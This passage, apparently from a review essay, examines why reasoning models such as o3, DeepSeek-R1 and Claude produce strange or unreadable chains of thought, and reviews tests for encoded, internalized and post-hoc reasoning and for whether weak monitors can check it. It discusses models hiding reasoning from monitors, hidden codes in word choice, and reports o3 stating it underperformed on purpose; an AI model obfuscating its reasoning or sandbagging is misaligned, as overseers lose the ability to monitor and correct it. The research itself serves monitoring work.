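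METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, published similar reasoning from its evaluation of GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller reprint one fragment of short broken lines, such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", with stray quotation marks. Other stretches contained runs of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every run had exactly 16 dots, so the dots can't have been a tally of anything, at least in the part METR printed. The program that splits text into tokens may store 16 dots as a single token, in which case GPT-5 was repeating one token.

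People shared these passages because they were striking, but the odd words in them were common. The 2025 study compared o3's vocabulary with web text from around 2017. While working on science puzzles, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appeared in the web text. If the word appeared there once in a million words, o3 used it about eight times in a thousand.

In the discussion under a later post, *the unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn first guessed that readers were seeing perhaps the strangest one in a thousand of o3's chains. A commenter replied that when o3 answered the GPQA science questions, it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in web text, and that almost all of o3's transcripts contained something odd. 1a3orn conceded that "the weird words are very common", but still held that the passages being shared were a selection. One of the study's researchers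 answered that the paper almost always printed randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones. Nobody in the discussion gave the share of chains with a completely unreadable passage, which would be a better measure of legibility than the frequency of single words.

Later OpenAI models had related habits. A commenter found the published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to o3's, including the words "marinade" and "illusions". 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's chains of thought, and that they learned the wording by imitation. If so, GPT-5 provides little independent evidence about how reward affects language. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex mixed languages instead. Apollo found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences and were more frequent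 when the model was stuck repeating itself.

### Six possible causes

If a model finds a more compact or effective way to think, reward will favor it, and the model could develop a new language in which it reasons better than in the old one. 1a3orn imagines this starting with single words, such as "watchers", taking on slightly special senses. Over a long training run, more words could acquire special senses and stranger connections to each other, until the text no longer resembled English. Alternatively, a model that switches between English and Chinese could do so more and more often until the two merged.

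The strange words could also be accidental by-products of training. 1a3orn calls these "spandrels", a term biologists use for features that evolve as side effects of other features. A method like GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, so it can reinforce words that didn't help. If o3 happened to produce a strange word just after a good piece of reasoning, training would have reinforced both, and o3 would later have repeated the word after similar reasoning.

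A model that is stuck on a problem may write nonsense to get some distance from an approach that isn't working, much as a person might go for a walk. It can't stop writing to take a break, and everything it has recently written influences what it writes next, so a few hundred tokens of nonsense may be its only way to do so. 1a3orn calls this refreshing the context and sees a possible example in the passage where o3 writes that it is going insane and then recovers.

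Deliberate obfuscation is the explanation that would worry developers most. A model might disguise its reasoning from the people who read it. 1a3orn includes this idea for completeness but sees no easy way for training to produce this behavior unless developers reward or punish the contents of the chain of thought.

Natural drift can occur without any benefit. People isolated on an island for four centuries would end up speaking differently, but their new speech need not suit life on the island any better than the old. The wording of a chain of thought may drift in the same way under RLVR.

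The last explanation is that a model may have learned two ways of proceeding that interfere with each other when one question triggers both. Similarly, someone who makes coffee and breakfast while distracted may put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge, although each habit works well by itself. The model's confusion shows up in the text it produces, whereas people can keep such confusion in their heads.

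The table lists the observations that 1a3orn thinks would support each explanation. More than one cause could operate in the same model, perhaps at different points in training.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the strange text | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| New and better language | Large loss of accuracy | Word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages |
| By-products | Little or no loss | Inside the network, the strange tokens have unusually little causal connection with the others |
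| Refreshing the context | Some loss | Strange text comes in large blocks, and less often in models that can use tools |
| Deliberate obfuscation | No prediction | More strange text when people are likely to check the reasoning |
| Natural drift | No prediction | Penalizing strange language costs no performance |
| Conflicting tendencies | No prediction | Strange text appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase greatly during training |

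The law in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/(r + b)^a, where a and b are constants. 1a3orn expects a new language to obey it because it seems to follow from very general principles. But if the principles are that general, meaningless text might obey it too. A poor fit would therefore be stronger evidence against a new language than a good fit would be for one.

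Researchers have since tried removing strange text from chains of thought, but the wording itself already makes some of the explanations less likely.

### What the wording suggests

Obfuscation is a poor explanation for these examples. If o3 wrote strangely to hide its reasoning, its wording should be stranger when people have a reason to check it. But "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in human text when o3 solved science puzzles and only 6,943 times as common in alignment tests, where its behavior was under scrutiny. In the
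 passages that repeat "vantage" and "disclaim", o3 also writes in plain English that it intentionally underperformed, which is what a model would have most reason to hide.

The same figures are evidence against conflicting tendencies as the main cause. In the reprinted passages, o3 does face a conflict, because it reasons that doing badly would obey the developer and disobey the user. But the odd vocabulary was at least as common on ordinary science questions, which contain no such conflict.

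1a3orn examined DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from the company that made R1, to see whether a new language was emerging elsewhere. DeepSeek had trained it with a penalty for long chains of thought and a reward for language consistency. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began in fairly complete sentences, then dropped verbs and spaces as it went on. It also invented abbreviations, such as "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

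*the unintelligibility is ours* shows that this shorthand saved no tokens, although it looks like something a model might develop to avoid the length penalty. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and 1a3orn's version with the words written out took 89. The model had probably learned from human notes what shorthand looks like and copied its appearance.

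A mistake in another chain of thought also suggests a human source. A Chinese phrase meaning "also don't know" ended in the wrong character, which is pronounced dào, like the correct one. People easily make this mistake when they type Chinese by its sound. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from text that someone had typed in a hurry.

These examples explain clipped notes better than they explain o3's wording. A commenter pointed out that people don't write things like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", even in private notes. 1a3orn agreed that o3 could learn to reason in an inhuman way, but expected developers to move away from such reasoning if it was less efficient than English.

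A new language can also look like ordinary English. One commenter on 1a3orn's typology observed that a model can describe a plan as firm, robust, smart or any of five other adjectives. A choice among eight words can carry three bits of information, and similar choices occur throughout a text. 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to build a second code on top of them. That makes a hidden code less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the picture game, two agents had apparently given a private meaning to the correct English sentence "Mike has a hat".

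1a3orn doubts that natural drift can fully explain the strange wording, because penalizing nonhuman language seems to reduce performance somewhat. The argument is weak if it relies on DeepSeek's ablation, which didn't establish that consistent language caused the drop. Drift therefore remains a serious possible explanation, as does the idea that the wording is an accidental by-product.

### Vestigial reasoning

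*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) extends the idea of by-products from odd words to whole chains of thought, including readable ones. Biddulph had assumed that RL would remove every useless token, but he came to think of it as more like evolution, which leaves organs behind after they have lost their use. A pattern of reasoning can survive because it once accompanied correct answers, even if it never caused them or no longer does.

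His main example is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, the model sometimes approved a Canadian by chance after a chain of thought about something else. Training reinforced that chain of thought along with the answer. Meanwhile, the model learned to base its answer directly on nationality without first mentioning it. After that, the chain of thought added little, but the reward did not discourage it.

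At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model answer without a chain of thought. The model had followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributed the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format.

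That reading may be too generous. If the rule called for approving half the applications, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the model would have lost between 37% and 52% of its advantage over guessing. The experiment can't separate the loss caused by the format from the loss caused by the missing text.

Arditi and colleagues also varied the rule, and their results fit Biddulph's account better. The model came to mention a fact about the applicant more often if chains of thought that used it tended to lead to the rewarded answer at the start of training, and less often if they tended to lead to the wrong one. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants who spend more than they earn. A model that brings up income will usually argue for the opposite decision and lose the reward, so training favors chains of thought that ignore income or play it down. The model can then learn to use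 income in its decisions while writing about something else, such as the applicant's master's degree.

A commenter predicted that penalizing length would eliminate most vestigial text. Biddulph agreed, but feared that the penalty would also encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a small counterexample, since DeepSeek penalized length and the model still wrote abbreviations that made its text longer.

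Jozdien, a commenter on 1a3orn's typology who was finishing a paper on illegible reasoning, suggested that the strange tokens express no reasoning but still help a little, perhaps because the network performs another round of computation for each token it writes. Bronson Schoen, another commenter, who had worked on the 2025 study, strongly agreed. On this view, removing the tokens would lower accuracy slightly, but so might any change that forced the model to write in an unfamiliar way.

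### Gibberish in Meta's coding model

Few developers have described strange text appearing partway through a training run. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its Code World Model, is one exception. It says that gibberish usually earns lower rewards and so becomes rarer at the beginning of RL, but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". A trajectory is everything the model writes and receives back during one attempt at a task.

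This matches the mechanism behind 1a3orn's by-products. The researchers saw the effect especially in software engineering tasks, where the model could take up to 128 turns and fill a context of 131,000 tokens before receiving a single reward. An attempt that long can contain a lot of stray text, all of which is reinforced if the program passes its tests. Meta's version of GRPO also had no KL penalty to limit drift in the model's wording. The researchers give no counts or samples, so it is unclear how bad the problem became.

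They stopped the increase with a filter. It discarded any attempt that contained even one token meeting two conditions. The token had to be rare, with a number above 100,000 in a vocabulary that lists common tokens first, and the model had to have given it a log probability below

−log(128,256) − 2,

where 128,256 is the size of the vocabulary. This works out at a probability of about one in a million, roughly a seventh of what the token would get if the model chose blindly from the whole vocabulary.

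The filter catches text to which the model assigns a low probability, so it probably wouldn't have caught the words o3 overused once they had become common in its output. A model that writes "marinade" thousands of times as often as people do no longer gives the word a tiny probability in the places where it tends to appear. The best time to stop this sort of drift is therefore early, before the reward has made the odd wording probable.

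### Safety training and the comparison with other companies

In the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, the study researcher attributed o3's extreme repetition of "disclaim" and "illusions" largely to safety training, an account that changes what the six explanations have to explain. OpenAI trained o3 for ability first and for safety afterwards, and the safety training applied supervised fine-tuning to the chain of thought itself. Chains of thought from before the safety training contained new terms and familiar words with new meanings, but not the extreme repetition.

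This surprised people on both sides of the argument, since training a model to imitate example texts should keep its wording close to them. If the account is right, reward for correct answers produced semantic drift in o3, but a different kind of training produced most of the babble. The red-socks story and the mental-walk idea would then lose their best-known evidence, because in both explanations reward for success causes the repetition. However, the account comes from a forum comment that points to published transcripts, and no one in the discussion offered a mechanism.

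The participants also disagreed about whether RL produces strange wording by default. One commenter read chains of thought from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other model families and found nothing nearly as strange as o3's. Even o3's reasoning from before the safety training seemed harder to read than any of theirs. This commenter and 1a3orn suspect that OpenAI's training had faults that better methods avoid.

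The study researcher objected that other companies may have trained their models' chains of thought to be readable. According to another participant, Anthropic has said that it applied RL directly to chains of thought until Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. If so, Claude's readable chains are weak evidence of what would happen without such pressure. But as the commenter who had compared the models replied, this reasoning can explain away any result, because it treats illegible chains as evidence of drift and legible ones as evidence of a hidden correction. A company could settle the matter by training one model twice, with and without pressure on the reasoning text, and publishing both sets of chains.

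### The complaint about Claude's prose

In 2026 users complained of a milder oddity in text from Anthropic's Claude models, particularly during coding, and called the style "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in ordinary English means that only owners can merge. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, who built a translator for the style, explains that its terms already exist in software engineering. The style is distinctive because of how often Claude uses these terms, how it combines them and how much it compresses its sentences.

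Two measurements go beyond such impressions, although neither deals with coding. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite's measure of distance from human word use was 19% lower for Claude Opus 5.5 (0.052) than for Opus 5 (0.064). Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as the human writers did.

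Arena, a platform that collects models' answers to users' questions, counted stylistic features. Playtech's Romanian news report *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* gives Arena's averages.

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Long dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

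These figures confirm that Claude's style differs from people's and changes between versions. They don't measure whether readers understand it, and neither analysis compares a model before and after RL, so they can't show that reward caused the difference. Sentence length is also a poor measure of clipped prose, because replacing a three-word sentence like "Merge is owner-gated" with a clearer one could raise the average.

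An Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude does attribute the style to training. IT之家's *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, a Chinese news report of September 2026, summarizes his explanation. After Opus 4.6, Anthropic emphasized mathematics and code more, and its models practiced writing technical explanations for other AI models to read. Some rewards favored text that models could understand, and others favored text that people could. Models can take in much denser text than people can, so the practice produced explanations that people found overloaded. He thinks Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance but doesn't claim that it writes better than Opus 4.6.

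This would be a mild version of what happened in the picture game, where speakers that practiced with a trained listener became less useful to people. The engineer knows the training firsthand, but his account came after the fact, and the news report cites no experiment for it. Anthropic could test it by giving people and models the same explanations and comparing how well each group answers questions about them.

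## Tests of whether strange reasoning text does any work

Researchers could test several of the explanations for o3's wording by removing the strange text from a chain of thought and measuring the loss of accuracy. Outsiders can't try this on o3 because OpenAI doesn't release its models' chains of thought, so researchers have looked for similar text in open models. One much-discussed study found plenty of it in DeepSeek-R1, but another researcher found none when running the same test on a different company's servers.

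### DeepSeek-R1 on two companies' servers

The original study was Jozdien's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jozdien gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, without the multiple-choice options, which made them harder. R1 answered each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored every chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read.

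In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code. nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and found its reasoning long but fluent, even on hard questions. The nonsense in Jozdien's paper looked like "token soup", as if the tokens had been picked almost at random, and didn't resemble o3's odd vocabulary. One sample concludes that "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot". nostalgebraist had seen such text before, in both final answers and chains of thought, from companies that ran R1 incorrectly.

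R1 is an open model, so companies other than DeepSeek can run it and sell access. Jozdien used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies. In the main experiment, every request went to Targon. nostalgebraist sent the same questions to another company, Novita, and changed nothing else. nostalgebraist also calculated the Targon figures below from Jozdien's published data.

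| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Chains scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jozdien's paper reports that 29.4% of chains scored 7 or more. nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the data, but the difference between the hosts is large either way. No chain from Novita scored above 5. In the three that scored 5, GPT-4o flagged problems such as convoluted chemical names and repetitive explanations.

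As far as anyone knows, Targon and Novita were running the same trained network, R1. But a server has to calculate the network's probabilities and draw tokens from them, and a mistake in either step can produce words to which the model assigns very low probability. Both companies apparently stored R1's weights in the same compressed eight-bit format, so compression doesn't explain the difference in legibility, although Jozdien had recalled that the hosts with legible chains were the ones that compressed the model to save memory.

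nostalgebraist didn't find a specific fault at Targon. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so there is no official version to compare with. The argument that Targon's version was the faulty one therefore rests on its answers. With about 300 samples from each host, chance could easily produce the four-point gap in correct answers, but the gap of more than eleven points in incorrect ones is harder to dismiss.

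The gap between the hosts was widest where Targon's chains had been least legible. Of the 60 chains that scored 7 or more, 42 led to wrong answers. On questions where the three original chains averaged at least 7, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Novita's error rate on all questions was only 28.8%, so these questions were hard for R1 even when it wrote clearly. Difficulty therefore explains some of the link between nonsense and error, but not the 30-point gap between the hosts. The comparison probably favors Novita somewhat, because the questions were selected for Targon's least legible chains, and a second Targon run might have gone better on them. Nostalgebraist couldn't check this because Targon had stopped offering R1 by the time of the re-run.

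If a server fault produced the garbled text, it wasn't language drift, because training on reward didn't cause it. The re-run doesn't cast doubt on DeepSeek's separate report of language mixing in R1-Zero.

### What Jozdien conceded and what he defends

Jozdien called the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad server setups had contaminated his results. He wrote that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He thought he should have tested R1's abilities on each host to find out which ran it properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Readers had also told him that GPT-4o gave some legible chains high scores for illegibility, which he considered a smaller problem.

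He did not think the wrong answers were strong evidence that illegible text is useless. Such text might help a model reach the right answer and still be worse than readable reasoning the model could have written. This would concern him if the model could use the text better than people monitoring it could. He pointed to another experiment in his paper, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions. Legibility and correctness were barely correlated across all the questions, though on many individual questions the more legible chains were correct more often or less often. He also thought, though not confidently, that his results for Alibaba's Qwen model depended less on the host.

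The lack of correlation is weak evidence about whether the model uses illegible text. Accuracy would be unrelated to legibility if the model used the illegible text well, but also if it ignored that text as padding. Some individual questions would show a correlation by chance.

nostalgebraist replied that the claim had been narrower than Jozdien took it to be. The nonsense did not help compared with what R1 could achieve by writing legibly. nostalgebraist suspected that it did not help compared with stopping early either, but had not tested this.

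To find out whether a model uses a strange passage, researchers have to remove it and see whether accuracy falls. Testing whether the strangeness itself helps requires a comparison with readable reasoning, since strange reasoning could be better than none but worse than a readable version. Removal may also lower accuracy simply because the edited chain differs from the kind of text the model normally writes and has learned to continue.

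The two runs of R1 allow a comparison between strange and readable reasoning. Nobody edited the chains, so unfamiliar text can't explain the difference. But a faulty server could have damaged R1's calculations as well as its wording, so the nonsense may not have caused the wrong answers. The comparison also can't show what would have happened if R1 had stopped writing when the nonsense began.

### A second repetition and the problem with grades

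*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports another attempt to reproduce the R1 result with Jozdien's code, which again produced no garbled chains. The highest-scoring chain, with a 5, works through a chemical synthesis in ordinary English. It repeatedly revises which parts of the molecule point up and which point down, and leaves part of the answer unresolved. It is tiring to read, but a chemist could follow it.

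The researcher also had GPT-4o rescore the original chains. The new scores largely matched the old ones, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the different result. However, this attempt also used Novita, so it makes a lucky run less likely but doesn't show how legible R1 is on a third company's servers.

The result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B did replicate. New chains scored about as high for illegibility as the original ones, or possibly higher. But when the researcher gave the same chains and instructions to several other grading models, their scores differed significantly from one another.

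GPT-4o's illegibility scores also reflected things other than nonsense. QwQ often switches to Chinese as it reasons, and chains with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score high. The researcher asked a smaller OpenAI model to translate a random sample of the non-English passages and judge whether they made sense in context. It judged almost all of them coherent. Chains with many expressions of doubt, such as "hmm" and "hold on", also tended to score higher, though text that expresses confusion can still be understandable.

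Jozdien tested QwQ by cutting off its reasoning chains where they first became illegible. Accuracy fell, which suggests that the model had been using the removed text. But the cut also removed any readable English that came later, and if GPT-4o had counted Chinese as illegible, some of the removed text may have been sound reasoning in Chinese. A fairer test would also cut readable chains of the same length at the same points and see whether accuracy fell by less.

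Scoring different faults separately would help. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a grading model to score legibility separately from coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They first checked that the scores changed when they deliberately degraded chains of thought. Several leading models scored highly on hard problems. High scores on both measures mean that a person could reach the answer from the text, which doesn't prove that the model reached it that way.

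### How much ordinary wording a model can lose

A test that removes strange text is hard to interpret without knowing how removing ordinary words affects accuracy. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) deleted all the natural language from reasoning chains that leading models had written, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Shuffling the lines made almost no difference. With both changes, models still answered correctly 83% of the time.

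By this test, even clear English sentences contribute almost nothing, so a small loss after deleting o3's "marinade" and "illusions" would not show that these words were less useful than the rest. The test is limited because it edits chains that are already complete. The model that wrote the chain had probably already worked out the quantities that matter, leaving them available in the text, but it may have needed the deleted sentences to work them out.

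Replacing the words during training is another way to test whether they matter, and it can also test Jozdien's suggestion that strange tokens help only by giving the network more computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an experiment in which models wrote a repeated filler token instead of a chain of thought and lost very little accuracy on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A network can check many combinations of three numbers in parallel.

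The same paper trained models on arithmetic word problems using reasoning from other problems. Their accuracy dropped sharply, relative to models trained on the correct reasoning, as problems required more operations. When each step depends on the previous result, it helps to write that result down, which irrelevant text doesn't do. Nonsense might therefore give a model some extra computation on problems it can solve in parallel, but it is a poor substitute for reasoning in long calculations. Because the models had learned to write the irrelevant reasoning, this test also avoids the problem of unfamiliar text.

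Training could provide a cleaner removal test for strange wording too. Researchers could train one copy of a model on chains with the strange passages deleted and another on the unedited chains, then compare their accuracy. Each copy would have been trained on the kind of text it reasons in. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) suggests that this is practical. When the researchers pruned chains to 70% of their tokens, 67.1% of the pruned chains were directly usable for training other models, and the rest needed only minor cleanup. However, they pruned ordinary reasoning, and the words they removed were often minor.

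Some strange text looks useless even without such a test. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, describes short bursts of random-looking tokens that interrupt a chain of thought. The developers found them with the same kind of filter Meta had used, stopped the model at each one and recorded the most probable alternatives. The model was unusually uncertain at these points, but its top choices still had significant probability. In the examples, the token was unrelated to the text before it, and the text after it mostly continued as if it weren't there.

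Such a burst starts with an unlucky sample. Targon's jumbled tokens may also have been an accident, caused by a fault in running R1. But the burst happens during training, and the developers found, as Meta had, that gibberish in rewarded chains was likely to reinforce itself.

### Diagnosing three kinds of misleading reasoning

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) test how a model uses its chain of thought. They measure how probable the model's answer is after the original chain, and again after deleting the chain, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with an equally long chain about an unrelated task.

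Together, the tests can distinguish several ways a chain may mislead a reader. In encoded reasoning, the chain carries information in a code that paraphrasing should destroy. In internalized reasoning, the model computes its answer while writing text whose content doesn't affect the answer. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches its answer first and then writes a justification. The table gives each test's expected effect on the probability of the original answer.

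| Chain of thought | Deleted | Paraphrased | Replaced with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalized | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

For deletion, the score is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′),

where p is the probability of the answer after the original chain and p′ is its probability without the chain. If deletion lowers the probability from 90% to 20%, the score is 0.88. If it has no effect, the score is zero. Replacement uses the same formula, while paraphrasing reverses the sign, so that a harmful paraphrase gets a negative score.

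The formula can exaggerate small changes when a model is nearly certain. A fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% scores 0.82, almost as much as a fall from 90% to 20%, although the model would still give the same answer 99 times in 100. A high score therefore shows that the chain affected the model's confidence, but not necessarily that the model needed the chain to reach its answer.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues built models with known faults. They chose three puzzles that a small Qwen model solved 15% to 18% of the time without a chain of thought and at least 92.5% of the time with one. One puzzle was to find the largest connected area of ones in a grid. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples for each puzzle. To produce encoded reasoning, they rewrote the chains with a fixed codebook that replaced numbers and key terms. To produce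 internalized reasoning, they used chains from a different puzzle. For post-hoc reasoning, they put the correct answer in the prompt.

As training went on, each fault showed up in the score meant to detect it. Deletion exposed post-hoc reasoning, paraphrasing exposed encoded reasoning, and replacement exposed internalized reasoning. The paraphrasing signal was clearest early in training, and on the grid puzzle it later faded. The researchers also struggled to teach a model encoded or internalized reasoning without reducing its accuracy, which may have distorted some scores.

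These models learned their faults by imitation, and the prompts for encoded reasoning included the whole codebook. The results show that the method can detect a code that researchers introduced, but not that reward produces one or that the method would find a code that had developed gradually.

The paraphrasing test is also hard to apply to text like o3's, because it works only if the paraphraser can preserve the meaning. Someone rewording "vantage illusions parted illusions" would have to guess what it meant. If accuracy then fell, the rewording could have destroyed a code hidden in the text, or the guess could have been wrong.

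Liu and colleagues acknowledge that edited text can disrupt a model because it is unfamiliar. Deleting or replacing a chain may take some models further from the text they trained on than others, which may inflate the scores of a model trained intensively on one format. They compare each specially trained model with the same model before that training, which removes differences in size and design. But the special training also changes which text is familiar. A model trained to use a code may do badly on a paraphrase because it has rarely seen plain wording in that position, even if the code carried no extra information.

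### Whether weaker models can follow the reasoning

Other researchers give the chain, unchanged, to a different reader. In the picture game, people did worse than the trained listener when a message relied on a private convention. Similarly, reasoning that helps only the model that wrote it should be of little use to a model that never trained with it.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They cut each chain at many points and gave the part before each cut to one of two weaker models (3.8 billion and about one billion parameters), which had to continue the reasoning and answer the question. A chain's "transfer utility" is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cuts.

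In the table, 1 is the best rank for transfer utility and the shortest average chain for length.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
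| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

R1 and QwQ, the models in the legibility dispute, wrote some of the most useful chains for weaker readers. This fits nostalgebraist's experience with R1, but the test used only chains that led to correct answers, on problems that all the large models had solved. That left out the cases most likely to contain strange text, since Jozdien's worst examples came mostly from questions that R1 got wrong.

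According to the study's abstract, the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Using only the ranks of the 12 models gives a correlation of about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

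Usefulness was more clearly connected to length, with longer chains tending to be more useful (correlation 0.68), and GPT-OSS-120B's chains were fairly short. A weaker model may struggle with a short chain because the chain skips steps, even if every sentence is plain English. Low transfer utility alone is therefore not a sign of a private language. However, length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length (correlation 0.73 between the original and adjusted rankings).

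They also asked weak models to judge whether a chain's reasoning was correct, which is closer to what a safety monitor does. Some wrong chains were natural failures, and others contained an error that a larger model had inserted. In mathematics, chains from models with high transfer utility were easier to check. On natural errors, the monitors' F1 score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their alarms that were right, averaged 0.85 for R1's chains and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's.

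On the science questions, which came from the same source as Jozdien's test of R1, no positive link between transfer utility and successful checking remained after adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the weak monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to spot the errors, which would mean that even a readable chain can be impossible for a monitor to check.

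## A proof and an experiment on when drift occurs

Tests on finished models can't show which kind of training made a chain of thought hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University, study this question in a preprint dated October 2, 2026. They prove three theorems about how far training can move a model's language from human language. They also train small models with SFT and with RLVR and measure how well other models can follow the reasoning. They conclude that drift arises when RLVR teaches a model a task that is new to it, and that developers can't limit drift without giving up reward. The experiment gives some support to the claim about new tasks. The claim about reward depends on a definition under which a model counts as drifting just because it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

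### What the definition measures

The definition compares two distributions over pairs, where each pair is a chain of thought z and an answer y. One distribution describes what people would write in reply to a prompt x, and the other, π, describes what the model writes:

drift(π) = E_x [ KL( P_human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

where E_x is the average over prompts. The human distribution comes first, so each text counts in proportion to how often people write it. Drift is large when the model has almost stopped writing something that people do write, and strange text that the model adds has little effect.

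Suppose a model writes exactly as people do half of the time and produces the same line of gibberish the other half. It is half as likely as people are to produce any given human text, so the drift is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Suppose another model always answers a prompt with the same paragraph of excellent English. People would also have written other paragraphs, which this model has zero probability of producing, so its drift is infinite. A high figure can therefore mean that a model's language is strange or only that its range of answers is narrow.

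The usual KL penalty in RL takes the two distributions in the opposite order, with the trained model first, and is much larger for gibberish. If people would write that line of gibberish once in a trillion replies, the reversed divergence of the half-gibberish model from human language is about 13 nats.

### Unbounded drift under RLVR and a ceiling under SFT

Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as a sequence of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. From one checkpoint to the next, the expected reward never falls in an RLVR run, and the cross-entropy never rises in an SFT run. Cross-entropy is the average of −log π over texts from the distribution behind the training examples, so it measures how badly the model predicts those texts. The proofs also assume that texts have a maximum length and that both people and models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

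Under these assumptions, drift in an RLVR run has no upper limit. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller take the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write for each prompt. They imagine a model π* that always writes this chain and then gives the right answer, and they blend it with the starting model π₀:

πₙ = (1/(n+1)) · π₀ + (1 − 1/(n+1)) · π*.

As n grows, the reward never falls, because π* is always right. The probability of every other chain shrinks toward zero, but people still write those chains, so the drift eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

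This result makes precise the earlier point that RLVR doesn't score wording. It doesn't show that real training follows such a path, since a model pretrained on human text would practically never write the least human chain. The proof also doesn't depend on the chain being strange. The drift would grow without limit in the same way if π* always wrote the same clear English solution.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an experiment that rewarded drift directly. Researchers trained small distilled R1 models using GRPO with a KL term that rewarded the models for diverging from their starting point. The models often kept their legible, correct reasoning and added long strings of repeated or random characters after it. They could earn the extra reward this way without developing a new way to reason.

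For SFT, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has a finite ceiling. The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy splits into two parts,

CE(D, π) = KL(D ‖ π) + H(D),

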